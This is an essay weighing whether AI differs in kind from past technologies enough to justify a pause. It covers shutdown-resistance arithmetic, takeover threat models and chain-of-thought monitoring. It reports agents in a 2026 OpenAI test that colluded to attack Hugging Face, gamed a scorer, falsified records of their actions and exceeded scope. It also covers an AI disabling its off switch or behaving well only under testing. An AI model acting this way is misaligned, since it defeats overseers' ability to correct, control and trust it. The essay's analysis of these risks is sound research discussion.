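An AI's particular goal hardly matters to whether it would resist being shut down. Suppose an AI scores 1 for finishing its task and 0 for failing, and its overseers will shut it down early with probability p. It can disable the off switch, but doing so lowers its score by c. It scores 1 − p on average if it leaves the switch alone and 1 − c if it disables it, so it disables the switch whenever p is greater than c, whatever the task is. Developers would like to add an aversion to resisting people, which would lower the score for disabling the switch by a further d, so that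 the AI resists only if p is greater than c + d. With p at 0.3 and c at 0.05, d has to be at least 0.25. Much of alignment research is about how to make d large and check that it is.

Testing an AI is difficult because one with the wrong goal has a reason to behave well during the test. A cracked boiler, by contrast, behaves the same whether or not it is being inspected. In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy's Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (2026), Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, compares testing such an AI to lending someone ten dollars to find out whether you can trust them with a billion, since the borrower can work out when stealing would be worthwhile.

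The philosopher Maarten Boudry objects in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026) that instrumental convergence relies on contested assumptions about how intelligence and motivation are related. The objection has merit because the argument assumes a system that pursues one goal consistently, and a system with weaker or shorter-lived aims would have less reason to protect itself.

The nearest precedent for AI is the corporation. In *Waiting for the Betterness Explosion*, a podcast episode with Hanania, the economist Robin Hanson describes firms as "superintelligences" that already exist. Firms pursue profit, and some fight attempts to restrain them, as tobacco companies did when they hid evidence about smoking for decades. But a firm consists of people, who can leak documents, refuse orders or go to prison. An AI would differ from a badly behaved company in kind, rather than just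 in degree, only if it could carry out its plans without human accomplices.

### Makers understand what they build

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the institute's president, describe AI as "grown, not crafted" in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, because training, rather than a programmer, sets its weights. The book's online companion, *Grown, Not Crafted*, argues that AI therefore violates many assumptions people usually make about human inventions.

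Soares explained the danger on the podcast Clearer Thinking with an analogy to evolution. Our ancestors evolved a taste for sugary and fatty food, which led them to eat healthily when such food was scarce. After people invented foods like Oreos and Doritos, the same taste led them to eat unhealthily. Similarly, a weak AI could do almost exactly what its developers want during training, but a small deviation could become a large one once a more capable system has more options. Developers who look only at how it behaved in training would not foresee this.

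Still, people have often built things they didn't understand. Yudkowsky himself points out that metallurgists before the twentieth century mixed, heated and cooled their alloys and recorded which recipes worked, without knowing anything about crystal structure. Doctors prescribed aspirin for some seventy years before anyone discovered how it relieves pain, and farmers bred better cattle long before the science of genetics existed.

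Makers of earlier technologies also learned by trial and error, so poor understanding alone makes AI different only in degree. But trial and error works only if people can see their errors and survive them. A metallurgist testing a sword didn't have to consider whether it was deliberately hiding its flaws, as an AI system might.

### Failures are local and survivable

The argument that there may be no second try is probably the most important one in the case for a pause. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of dangers he published in 2022, Yudkowsky allowed that ordinary human science could solve the alignment problems he described, given a hundred years and unlimited retries, but he fears that people will get neither.

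He illustrates this with three failures. In November 1982 engineers sent a software update to Viking 1, a lander on Mars, to protect its battery. The update overwrote the software that pointed the antenna, so the lander could no longer receive corrections from Earth, and the engineers never regained contact. A decade later NASA lost the Mars Observer, an $813 million probe, three days before it was due to enter orbit. The best guess is that fuel vapours had leaked into the feed lines over eleven months in zero gravity and exploded when the engine restarted. NASA knew the physics and had flown earlier probes, but tests on Earth could not exactly reproduce those conditions. In May 1940 German forces got around the strongest fortifications of the Maginot Line by crossing the Ardennes faster than French planners had thought possible, and France learned from the mistake only after it had lost.

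Superintelligence could combine all three problems. An AI that resists shutdown would prevent people from correcting it. Developers can experiment safely only on systems too weak to kill everyone, so they would have to rely on results from those systems when building one powerful enough to do so. If the results didn't carry over, there might be nobody left to try again.

Several researchers think this underrates how much people can learn from weaker systems. Paul Christiano, quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Irretrievability*, expects people to learn "a lot about alignment from experiments and trial and error". Sam Marks, quoted in the same discussion, suggests that AI systems may try to deceive people before they are good at it, which would give developers some chances to catch and correct them. Carlsmith (2024), in *On "first critical tries" in AI alignment*, points out that people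 sometimes get complicated things right first time. The Moon landing worked because engineers could practise in situations that were similar enough but much less dangerous.

Yudkowsky replies that he has never denied that people can learn from weaker systems, but he doubts that they can learn enough. The disagreement is therefore about how much people can learn and how much they need to, and one participant in the discussion fairly complained that his essay offers no way to estimate either. Historical examples can't resolve this either. Another reader noted that Germany also had only one try in 1940, and its plan worked. Having only one attempt makes failure more serious, but it doesn't make failure likely. Carlsmith gives the example of drinking from a new bottle of water, which nobody worries about even though they couldn't try again if the water were poisoned.

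Carlsmith also says the decisive attempt would come the first time AI systems have what he calls a decisive strategic advantage, roughly the ability to kill or disempower all humans if they tried. He distinguishes four versions of this advantage, which differ in how many systems would have to turn against people and whether they would have to cooperate.

| Advantage | What it means | Carlsmith's view of avoiding it |
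|---|---|---|
| Unilateral | One AI agent could take over without help from other AIs | Plausible, and worth working towards |
| Coordination | A group of AI agents could take over together and is able to coordinate | Harder, because people may need some AIs to keep others in check |
| Short-term correlation | AI agents would disempower humanity if they all sought power within a short period, even without coordinating | Harder still, because cutting off contact between AIs is not enough |
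| Long-term correlation | AI agents would do so over a long period, even without coordinating | Easier than the short-term version, because people have time to notice and respond |

A single fatal launch is only one possibility, and governments could try to avoid it by preventing any AI system from becoming powerful enough to beat everyone else. Yudkowsky would say that this plan also has to work the first time. He expects superintelligent systems to make deals with one another and leave people out.

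Even after a success, the danger would remain, because developers would go on to build stronger systems. By one reader's rough calculation, the risk would have to fall fast enough from each system to the next, not merely fall. Suppose the chance of an irrecoverable failure is 1/2 for the first dangerous system, 1/3 for the next, 1/4 for the one after, and so on, with each chance independent of the others. The probability of surviving the first n systems is 1/2 × 2/3 × 3/4 and so on, which comes to 1/(n + 1) and shrinks towards zero. If the chances are instead 1/4, 1/9, 1/16 and so on, the probability of surviving them all never falls below one half.

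The same arithmetic applies to nuclear weapons, the best-known precedent. Nielsen (2026) recalls in *Which Future?* that on at least two occasions a single person prevented a full-scale nuclear exchange. He also describes Castle Bravo, an American bomb test in 1954. The designers expected a blast of 6 megatons and got 15, because a form of lithium they had thought inert reacted. Eight years earlier, physicists had investigated whether a thermonuclear explosion would set fire to the atmosphere and correctly concluded that it would not. A mistake about the atmosphere, unlike the one about lithium, would not have been survivable.

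Engineered pathogens are a closer match, because a virus copies itself and nobody can recall it. Nielsen, a researcher at the Astera Institute, worries about AI that helps people design such pathogens. The makers of Evo 2, a model trained on about 128,000 genomes, left out viruses that infect humans, other animals and plants. But the model's weights are public, which nobody can undo, and Nielsen therefore thinks it nearly certain that somebody could quickly restore the missing ability with further training.

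The possibility of an irrecoverable failure therefore makes AI different in kind from cars or smartphones, but nuclear weapons and dangerous viruses also carry this risk. Governments already treat those as exceptions, which helps advocates of a pause. Their opponents can reply that AI may not belong in this group. Understanding AI's *The case for AI doom isn't very convincing* argues that Yudkowsky and Soares greatly overestimate the power superhuman intelligence would bring and underestimate how easily people could keep control.

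### People do the improving, at human speed

Advocates fear that AI, unlike a car, could design its own successor, and that each generation would do so faster than the last, a process called recursive self-improvement. If people took 12 months to develop a new AI system, that system developed the next one in 6 months, and the time kept halving, the total (12 + 6 + 3 + 1.5 + ...) would never exceed 24 months, so every later generation would arrive within two years. But if building chips and running experiments took at least 3 months however clever the researchers were, the intervals would settle at 3 months, and progress would be fast but far from explosive.

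An example with invented numbers illustrates the dispute. If regulators need 18 months to investigate a failure and write a new rule, they fall one generation behind when developing each generation of AI takes a year, and six behind when it takes three months. Nielsen worries that superintelligence might create a similar gap by uncovering new dangers ten or a hundred times faster than people do, while many defences depend on institutions that move at their usual speed.

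People have long complained that law lags behind technology. A signatory of the 2023 letter, writing in The Conversation, explains the lag with the writer Stewart Brand's idea of "pace layers", in which technology and commerce change quickly while law and culture change slowly and keep things stable. This explanation applies to social media and railways as well as AI.

Automated trading has outpaced people more than most technologies have. On 6 May 2010 it helped send American share prices into a steep fall, and they recovered most of the loss within about half an hour, before most people could have understood what was happening. Exchanges then adopted new automatic halts for individual shares. This was possible because exchanges can stop trading programs, and because investors had lost only money, not their lives.

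Speed is a difference of degree as long as people approve each step and can stop the process. It would become a difference in kind if AI systems developed their successors without people, because nobody could then notice a mistake before the next system inherited it. Hanson doubts that progress will be so fast. He thinks that firms are already superintelligences and that they improve slowly and incrementally. He puts the chance of anything like Yudkowsky's scenario below 1 per cent.

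### People remain necessary to production and government

Carlsmith observes that no human today could take over the world without the cooperation of other humans. Even a dictator needs soldiers, officials and taxpayers. This dependence gives ordinary people power, because they can strike, refuse an order or move their money, and governments and employers have to take that into account.

AI that could do all of their work would weaken this power, even if no system disobeyed anyone. A company would replace its staff because machines were cheaper, and a government would replace its officials because machines made fewer mistakes. Each decision could be sensible, but by the time people wanted to reverse these decisions, they might have little left to bargain with. AI would then break the last assumption, because people could still see the mistake but couldn't make anyone fix it.

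Earlier automation replaced people in one task after another, and most of them found other work that machines could not do. Large companies have also concentrated power without making workers unnecessary. So far AI has differed from earlier automation in degree, and this will remain true while there is important work that only people can do. Replacing people completely would be a difference in kind, but it would probably happen slowly enough for governments to respond with taxes, labour law and rules about which decisions people must make, provided they start early.

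### "Pausing AI is progress"

Holly Elmore and Felix De Simone, the executive director and organising director of the campaign group PauseAI US, rely on several of these differences in their essay "Pausing AI is progress". They say they like technology and agree that it has done incalculable good. But they think progress means technology that becomes safer and more reliable, and they see little progress in an aircraft that loses a door in midair, as a Boeing 737 MAX did. They argue that a pause would give researchers time to build AI properly, without the pressure of a race.

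Elmore and De Simone accuse people who equate progress with speed of two errors: lumping all technologies together regardless of what each one does, and hindsight bias, which means looking back only at successful technologies and assuming that future ones will turn out just as well. They argue that AI doesn't belong in a group with smartphones and steam engines, because every technology so far has been "an extension of human brains and human hands" and none had agency. Superintelligent AI, in their view, could have goals that conflict with ours and be far better at achieving them. They consider nuclear weapons a closer comparison but still an inadequate one, and prefer to compare superintelligence to a rival species, like the *Homo sapiens* who entered Ice Age Europe and outcompeted the Neanderthals.

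Elmore and De Simone would continue the pause even after somebody solves alignment, the point at which most arguments for a pause would end it. They imagine an obedient superintelligence that gives such good advice that people let it write their laws and plan their future. In this scenario humanity survives, perhaps happily, as "a domesticated species". They would therefore keep the pause in place until there are also institutions that people have strong reason to trust, plans for job losses and for keeping human judgement in law and politics, safeguards against control by private companies or single countries, and broad consent, for instance through a global referendum. They also ask for a cultural shift towards thinking about future generations. They borrow from the philosopher Toby Ord the idea of a "Long Reflection", a period of safety in which humanity would decide what it ultimately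 values.

No government could tell when these conditions had been met, and no worldwide referendum has ever been held, so in practice their pause would be very close to a prohibition. Their aircraft comparison supports safety standards for AI, but it doesn't support treating AI as an exception. After the accident in January 2024, American regulators grounded the affected planes, had them inspected and let them fly again within about three weeks. That was ordinary regulation, and it worked because all five assumptions hold for aircraft.

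### Is superintelligence like a rival species?

The Neanderthal comparison is partly right, because a more capable group can ruin a less capable one without hating it, just by taking what it needs. Russell makes a similar point with what he calls the gorilla problem, arguing that the survival of gorillas now depends on humans, their close relatives, and that ours might come to depend on the goodwill of superintelligent machines.

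But the Neanderthals did not build *Homo sapiens*, and they couldn't inspect the newcomers in advance or select the friendly ones. Boudry and Friederich develop this objection in *The Selfish Machine?*, in reply to Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, who argued that natural selection will make AI systems selfish. Natural selection requires that individuals vary, that some variants survive and reproduce better than others, and that offspring inherit the differences. Hendrycks argues that a competitive market for AI meets all three conditions.

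Boudry and Friederich think this is true but proves little, because evolution can be more or less Darwinian. Wild animals change through small random variations that they pass on to their young, and nobody plans the result. AI developers borrow ideas from rival systems, redesign their own in large leaps, and can partly predict what a change will do. They also decide which systems to copy, which makes AI more like a domesticated animal than a wild one. People bred dogs to be friendly, and competition between breeders did not turn them back into wolves. AI companies compete mostly to sell systems that do what customers ask.

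The authors allow one exception, which they call "going feral". If superintelligent AIs reproduced without human supervision, selection would favour the ones that were hardest to switch off, and the danger would be grave. According to Quillette, the biologists Viktor Müller and Eörs Szathmáry and the AI researcher Luc Steels make a similar distinction between "breeder" and "ecosystem" scenarios. They add that AI able to evolve might become dangerous long before it reached human-level intelligence. Boudry thinks that scenario is further off than they suggest.

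The objection greatly weakens the idea that AI will be aggressive because evolution made us aggressive. It does less to answer Russell's coffee argument, in which a system, whatever its origins, protects itself because doing so helps it complete its task. Boudry and Friederich deliberately leave that argument aside. The comparison with domestication is also only partly reassuring. Breeders could see which puppies bit people, and they survived the bites. A developer can select only for good behaviour under observation, and a system that recognised the test could behave well only to pass it.

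The comparison still shows that one species can be at the mercy of another. Gorillas and pet dogs are both at ours, but dogs have done much better because people want them around. The outcome therefore depends on what the stronger side wants, not just on the gap in intelligence. This brings the argument back to whether developers can give AI the right goals and know that they have done so.

A more radical reply accepts that AI might replace us but denies that this would be new. *AI risks are not fundamentally unique*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that farming societies wiped out entire hunter-gatherer cultures. For those cultures it was the end of the world, but humanity survived, and a civilisation of digital minds might similarly survive humanity. The author expects peaceful coexistence and would consider violence by AI a terrible tragedy. The example is a poor argument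 against a pause, because hunter-gatherers who foresaw what farming would do to them would have had an excellent reason to stop it.

### Which difference matters most?

Advocates who agree that AI is an exception give different reasons. Lawfare quotes Yudkowsky and Soares's prediction that everyone will die if anyone builds superintelligence "using anything remotely like current techniques". The qualification is important because their argument depends on developers not understanding what they are growing and getting no second try. A much better science of AI could therefore, in principle, change Yudkowsky and Soares's minds.

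Russell puts more weight on the gap in ability. Boudry and Friederich quote him asking whether people can keep their "supremacy and autonomy" alongside machines much more intelligent than they are. A better understanding of AI would help only if it let people keep control of something smarter than themselves.

Nielsen sees rogue AI as a special case of a wider problem, which is that a deep understanding of nature can always do harm as well as good. Superintelligence might discover cheap and simple ways to destroy civilisation, which he calls "recipes for ruin", and an obedient AI could give one to anyone who asked. He would therefore put much of the effort into protecting the world around the technology. He compares this to fire, which we deal with through building codes, better materials and alarms rather than by making matches safe. Americans spent more than $300 billion a year on these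 measures as of 2014. Elmore and De Simone's longer list of conditions shows that they would keep the pause even if AI were obedient and the world well defended.

### Which differences would justify a pause?

Most of these differences, taken one at a time, call for ordinary regulation. Governments already have rules for dangerous dogs and dishonest companies. Where makers don't understand their product, regulators can require trials before it goes on sale, as they do with medicines. Waiting periods and automatic halts can slow a process that moves too fast. Nuclear weapons can destroy cities, yet governments keep them under guard rather than give them up. Guarding a bomb is easier than guarding a system that could plan its own escape.

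The case for a pause on the grounds of losing control depends on three properties together: the AI pursues goals that may conflict with ours, its makers cannot check those goals, and a failure could be irrecoverable. When all three hold, testing can't show that the system is safe, and people can't rely on an accident to learn how to fix it. If any one is missing, there is a less drastic remedy. If developers could reliably read a system's goals from its weights, they could reject the dangerous systems before release. If the system had no goals of its own, it would have no motive to cheat on a test. If every failure were survivable, people could correct AI gradually, as they did with dogs.

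Speed mainly affects when a pause would have to begin. If AI's abilities grow slowly and visibly, a government could let developers continue until they are close to the danger. If AI can improve itself quickly, the government has to stop them earlier, since it may not get another chance. The possibility that AI makes people unnecessary is a reason to make a pause longer, or to attach political conditions to ending it, but it doesn't require an immediate halt.

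Nielsen's recipes for ruin need a separate argument, because an AI without any goals could still supply them. The risk they pose might justify stopping work on particular abilities, such as virus design, or banning the publication of certain models' weights. It would justify halting all frontier training only if developers could not keep those abilities out of general-purpose models or away from people who would misuse them.

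Nobody knows whether future systems will have the three properties. Someone who gives each a 50 per cent chance and treats them as independent would put the chance of all three at 12.5 per cent. They probably aren't independent, because a more capable system is likely to be both harder to check and able to do more damage, so the combined chance could be as high as 50 per cent. Neither number is the chance of disaster, since a system's goals could be harmless even if nobody can check them.

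## How far do present AI systems show these differences?

Nobody has built a superintelligence, so the evidence has to come from weaker systems. The clearest sign that AI agents will break rules to get a result is a cybersecurity test that went wrong at OpenAI in July 2026. Most of the evidence on self-improvement comes from one company, Anthropic, which decides how much of it outsiders may see.

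### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI's test used a benchmark called ExploitGym, in which an AI agent must break into a piece of software using only one specified weakness. On 8 July the company launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work alone. ExploitGym's creators estimate that 30 to 40 per cent of the programs can't be broken into in the required way, so many of the agents had an impossible task.

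OpenAI later let two METR staff members and the chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety group, investigate what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents found a way to write to one another and had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. About 700 of them attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, and managed to run their own code on its servers. About 95 per cent of the agents were copies of a research model that OpenAI never meant to release. The rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, a publicly available model, though OpenAI had switched off its cybersecurity filters for the test.

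Wijk and colleagues found that many of the agents already knew their task was impossible and hoped to learn how the automated scorer worked so that they could trick it into passing them. Early reports had given a slightly different motive, that the agents were looking for the answers to their tasks. Tricking the scorer is reward hacking, but here hundreds of agents organised it together. Their written reasoning shows that they realised the attack was out of scope and unethical, but joined because they thought it would help the group. At the height of the attack, 533 agents were active on the message board, and more than 90 per cent of them quickly took part. At least one refused. In an excerpt quoted in the LessWrong discussion of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, it calls the activity malicious and stays out.

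The agents also tampered with evidence, which a faulty boiler doesn't do. At least a fifth of those studied showed a clear interest in altering the records of their own actions, and agents had put false entries in about 7 per cent of the records. All the false entries the investigators found were small experiments meant to fool the scorer rather than a human reader.

Some agents volunteered for experiments that would probably ruin their own chances, and several crashed or ended their own runs to get information for the others. This fits badly with the idea that any goal-seeking system will protect itself. It is not very reassuring, though, because it means the group could pursue a goal that no single agent would have reached, and stopping one agent would not have stopped the rest.

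The investigation had serious limits. It lasted six days on OpenAI's premises, and the investigators could not query the research model that did most of the damage. OpenAI set its scope, which excluded how training had produced the behaviour and whether the agents would have done something worse in other circumstances. METR wants independent investigators to answer such questions after any similar incident, and their work could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*.

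### Was it only a badly run test?

A much less alarming description is that OpenAI gave its agents impossible tasks by mistake, weakened their safeguards on purpose and failed to keep them apart, and the agents then kept trying, as people had trained them to do. Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that the models had no malicious intent, and quoted Adrien Carreira, who worked on Hugging Face's own analysis, as saying that the agent "wasn't trying to break things". One OpenAI researcher pointed out that the agents had learned in training to cooperate with other agents in some situations, so they may have mistaken messages from other agents for instructions. The harm was also tiny compared with the catastrophes that advocates of a pause warn about.

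Anthropic's experience supports part of this reading. That summer, it disclosed that its own models had breached three outside organisations, also in misconfigured tests.

In its defence, OpenAI also states in a heading of its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* that the guardrails on its commercial products would have flagged the incident as unsafe. That may be true, but nobody outside the company has confirmed it, and detection only helps if somebody acts on it. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments, and that the agents also got into other companies' systems. The behaviour first appeared in May, more than two months before the attack, and OpenAI concluded that alignment had failed as much as security had, according to CyberScoop's *OpenAI*.

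The less alarming account is right that the agents showed no malice, but Russell's argument about fetching coffee requires only a system that treats obstacles, including human rules, as problems to get around. It is also a stretch to say that the agents were just doing their assigned task, because their instructions specified one method and they knew they were using others. OpenAI's own *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) calls their actions "misaligned with the goals of their assigned tasks". Better isolation would have prevented this attack, but the agents would have kept the same inclinations.

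So far, people have been able to recover from such failures. Hugging Face survived, the agents' runs ended and OpenAI published a plan for tighter security and closer monitoring. This is how people learned to make cars safer, and it counts against the claim that AI accidents leave no chance to learn. One of the investigators draws a gloomier lesson in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me* and calls the attack "a major warning shot" that might be the last. Both views fit the facts, because people could stop these agents, so the attack is little evidence of what would happen if they couldn't.

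### A quarter of the research does not mean a quarter more progress

Anthropic publishes an index of how much of its AI research and development Claude, its own model, leads. The figure was under 1 per cent in February 2026 and 26 per cent in August. Humans still supervised that work, as Rodriguez, in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, points out, and Anthropic used its own models to produce the ratings. ("RSI" is short for recursive self-improvement.)

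A rise like that sounds like runaway progress, but the share of work that AI does is a poor guide to how fast the work gets done. Suppose AI takes over a share *s* of a one-year project and does it *k* times as fast as people did, while people do everything else at their old speed. The project now takes

(1 − *s*) + *s*/*k* years.

With *s* at 0.26 and *k* at 10, this comes to 0.766 years, so the project goes about 1.3 times as fast. If AI did its share instantly, the project would still take 0.74 years, about 1.35 times as fast, because people would still have to do the rest of the work. Waiting for chips or experiments also limits the speedup.

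AI's share of the work can also rise because it does extra work that nobody would have bothered to do before. Some of this work is useful. One Anthropic researcher told METR that colleagues had found promising directions because they could have Claude try ten ideas and see which worked. But nine of those ten ideas raise Claude's share without advancing the research much.

Figures for individual productivity have the same problem. In the second quarter of 2026, a typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code per day as in 2024, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*. The company says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain, because it measures quantity, not quality. By October, staff who used the best internal model estimated in informal Slack polls that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI, The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic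 using AI to speed up its own development?* reports. METR (2026) had found in May that an earlier staff survey offered little evidence about risk, partly because so few people took part and people are bad at judging their own speedup.

Even if the staff were right about how much faster they work, the company could have sped up much less. Someone who becomes 12 times as fast at 55 per cent of the work, and no faster at the rest, is only about twice as fast overall.

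### How METR measured Anthropic's pace

METR's researchers worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether progress had sped up. The team was equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, held around fifteen interviews and took no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). Their main public measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. Researchers can plot that number for each new model and compare how steeply it rises before and after a given date.

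Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reproduces METR's main findings. Since October 2025 the index has risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95 per cent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR's overall estimate is that the pace has doubled, though it would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3. It is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the change.

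METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration. On the simplest reading, if the pace doubled, it would have risen to only about 1.2 times its earlier level without AI. Ryan Greenblatt, who co-wrote the Hugging Face report, had expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. According to Rodriguez, Greenblatt now says he was seriously wrong.

There are good reasons to doubt the figure of 2. METR's estimate from the index ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the method of analysis, and it falls to 1.4 when the data include models from all developers. METR suggests that the lower figure may arise because Anthropic's earlier models looked weaker than they were, or because its models suit the benchmarks less well than its competitors' do. The philosopher Toby Ord also arrives at about 1.4, but he argues that Anthropic's Mythos model came from an unusually large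 training run, which would bring a one-off jump and not a lasting change in pace. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) adds two caveats from METR, that the index covers easily checked tasks and that progress before October 2025 may have been unusually slow.

Defenders of the estimate reply that the index was never the main evidence. Rodriguez reports that Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, calls it merely the part that Anthropic didn't redact. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic removed a majority of the evidence METR found most informative, to keep other developers from learning how to speed up. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations. Anthropic's reason is sensible, because the race would get faster if outsiders could copy the methods. But the redactions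 leave the public with little basis for choosing between 1.4 and 2. Some acceleration seems likely on either figure, but accepting the higher one requires a good deal of trust in METR.

### Has Anthropic crossed its own line?

Anthropic has set a warning threshold at the point where AI lets it make two years of progress in one. In August it told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the private version of that report was less definite. In it, Anthropic gave a central estimate of just under 2 and conceded that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators.

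This gap is very small, and the wording made it look bigger. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with the company that the models it had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Rodriguez reports that Anthropic has since said in a stock market filing that it has crossed the threshold. The filing bases this partly on measurement and partly on what Anthropic expects from its next models, so it does not establish that the pace has doubled and stayed there.

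Even a lasting doubling would not be recursive self-improvement as long as people direct the research. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, said in response to METR that AI is speeding up the company's research but "it's hard to say exactly how much". He also noted METR's conclusion that AI cannot yet make the most important contributions to training on its own, in a statement reprinted in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, which is scathing about Anthropic's motives, quotes Amodei as saying on 30 November that AI cannot yet build its own successor but may be able to "in the near future".

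### When would progress feed on itself?

Whether faster research leads to still faster research also depends on how much harder each improvement is than the last. In July, Parker Whitfill and Tom Cunningham introduced a paper on this problem in a note for METR. The paper models how AI could speed up AI research and whether the feedback could be strong enough to sustain itself.

AI progress speeds up only if AI's contribution to research grows faster than the difficulty of that research. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the present generation of AI took 12 months to develop and each new generation needs twice as much research as the last. If each generation makes researchers 1.5 times as productive as the one before did, the next takes 12 × 2/1.5 = 16 months and the one after that about 21, so progress slows down even though AI is helping more and more. If each generation makes them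 2.5 times as productive instead, the intervals shrink to 9.6 months and then to about 7.7.

Researchers would need to follow the speedup over several generations to determine which case we are in, because Claude's share of the work and a single doubling of the pace aren't enough evidence. METR found no sign that a lack of computing power, data or ideas would stop progress in the next twelve months, but it changed its mind about the bottlenecks several times during the study and isn't confident in the result. The same uncertainty makes it hard to dismiss the possibility of further acceleration.

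### What developers can see inside a model

Interpretability researchers try to work out what happens inside a trained model. They can find patterns of activity that go with a concept, such as a place or a kind of deception, and test their guess by strengthening or suppressing the pattern and watching how the output changes. This gives good evidence that something is present in a model, but it cannot yet prove that something is absent, because nobody has a complete list of the patterns in a frontier model. A government would need proof of absence to be sure that a system had no harmful goals.

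Developers have had more practical success with reading a model's chain of thought, the notes it writes to itself while it works. The Hugging Face agents discussed cheating openly in theirs, and although many wanted to falsify the record of their actions, they showed little interest in disguising their reasoning. Without these notes, Wijk and colleagues could hardly have established what the agents were trying to do. OpenAI now plans to rely more on this kind of monitoring.

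But reading the notes is a lot of work. Wijk and colleagues had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of words or word fragments long. They gave most of the reading to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that had carried out the attack. It often adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reading about. The investigators did not catch it lying to them, but they could not rule out that it had. Developers who use AI to monitor AI in daily operation have the same problem and less time to check.

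Chains of thought may also become less useful for monitoring. OpenAI has said that the reasoning of GPT-6 Astra became harder to monitor. If the trend continues, developers will lose the best way they have to see how a model reasons, and interpretability can't yet replace it. A readable chain of thought also doesn't prove that a model has good intentions, since the model could leave out anything it didn't need to write down.

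### What AI can and cannot do

AI could make people unnecessary only if it were good at nearly everything, including tasks that were new to it. One test of this is ARC-AGI-3, which puts a system into unfamiliar, game-like environments without instructions or a stated goal. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* reports that Claude Opus 5 led in July 2026 with 30.2 per cent, after solving five tasks that no earlier model had solved. In September, less than two months later, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, gave GPT-6 Astra 62.7 per cent on its standard set-up and 99.9 per cent on one that uses OpenAI's features for managing the model's working memory. The software around a model can evidently matter as much as a new generation of models.

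In the Hugging Face investigation, GPT-5.6 Sol produced well over a thousand pages of analysis for the investigators, which were often hard to follow and buried the most important findings. It also made mistakes that nobody noticed for some time, so people still can't leave this work to AI alone. Wijk and colleagues believe that a reasonable human researcher with enough time would have avoided most of these mistakes. They also say that they could not have got through so much material in the time they had without AI.

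Benchmarks may also understate progress. METR notes that AI's scores on mathematics tests have not started rising much faster, even though AI has begun to help settle famous problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warned in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (20 November 2026) that the abilities that matter for AI research are also getting harder to measure.

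Present AI systems show signs of most of the claimed differences, but none in full. The difference that would most justify a pause is a failure that people cannot undo, and no such failure has occurred.

| Claimed property | Best evidence for it | Best evidence against it | What nobody has measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pursues results in ways people have forbidden | About 700 agents attacked Hugging Face although they knew it was out of scope | Impossible tasks, weakened safeguards and training to cooperate all contributed; some agents sacrificed their own success | Whether the agents would have done worse, and what in their training caused the behaviour |
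| Has goals its makers cannot check | Agents falsified about 7% of the records studied; Astra's reasoning became harder to monitor | The agents described their cheating openly in their chains of thought | Whether a model that appears safe has no harmful goals |
| Can fail irrecoverably | OpenAI missed warning signs for weeks | People stopped the agents and learned from the attack | How a much more capable group of agents would respond to being stopped |
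| Improves itself | Anthropic's progress on well-specified tasks has roughly doubled in pace, probably mostly because of AI | People still direct the research; other readings of the data give 1.4 times | Whether the speedup grows from one generation to the next faster than the difficulty does |
| Makes people unnecessary | Claude led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development in August, up from under 1% in February | People supervised that work; AI makes errors in long investigations that a careful person would avoid | Speed and quality on messy work that is hard to grade |

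## Does the record of past technologies show that the fears are misplaced?

Technological optimists think that new technology has made life better overall and that people should deal with its harms as they appear. Many regard the fear of AI as the latest in a long run of false alarms. *Don't 'Pause' A.I. Research* (Bailey 2023), an article in the libertarian magazine Reason, gives several examples. The philosopher Bertrand Russell said in 1963 that, because of nuclear war, the odds were about three to one against humanity surviving the century. In 1968 the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions would die of famine in the 1970s. In 1970 the head of the Smithsonian Institution forecast that 75 per cent of animal species would be extinct before 2000. In 2002 a petroleum geologist warned that a peak in oil production might bring war, starvation and "possibly even the extinction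 of homo sapiens".

### The optimists' case

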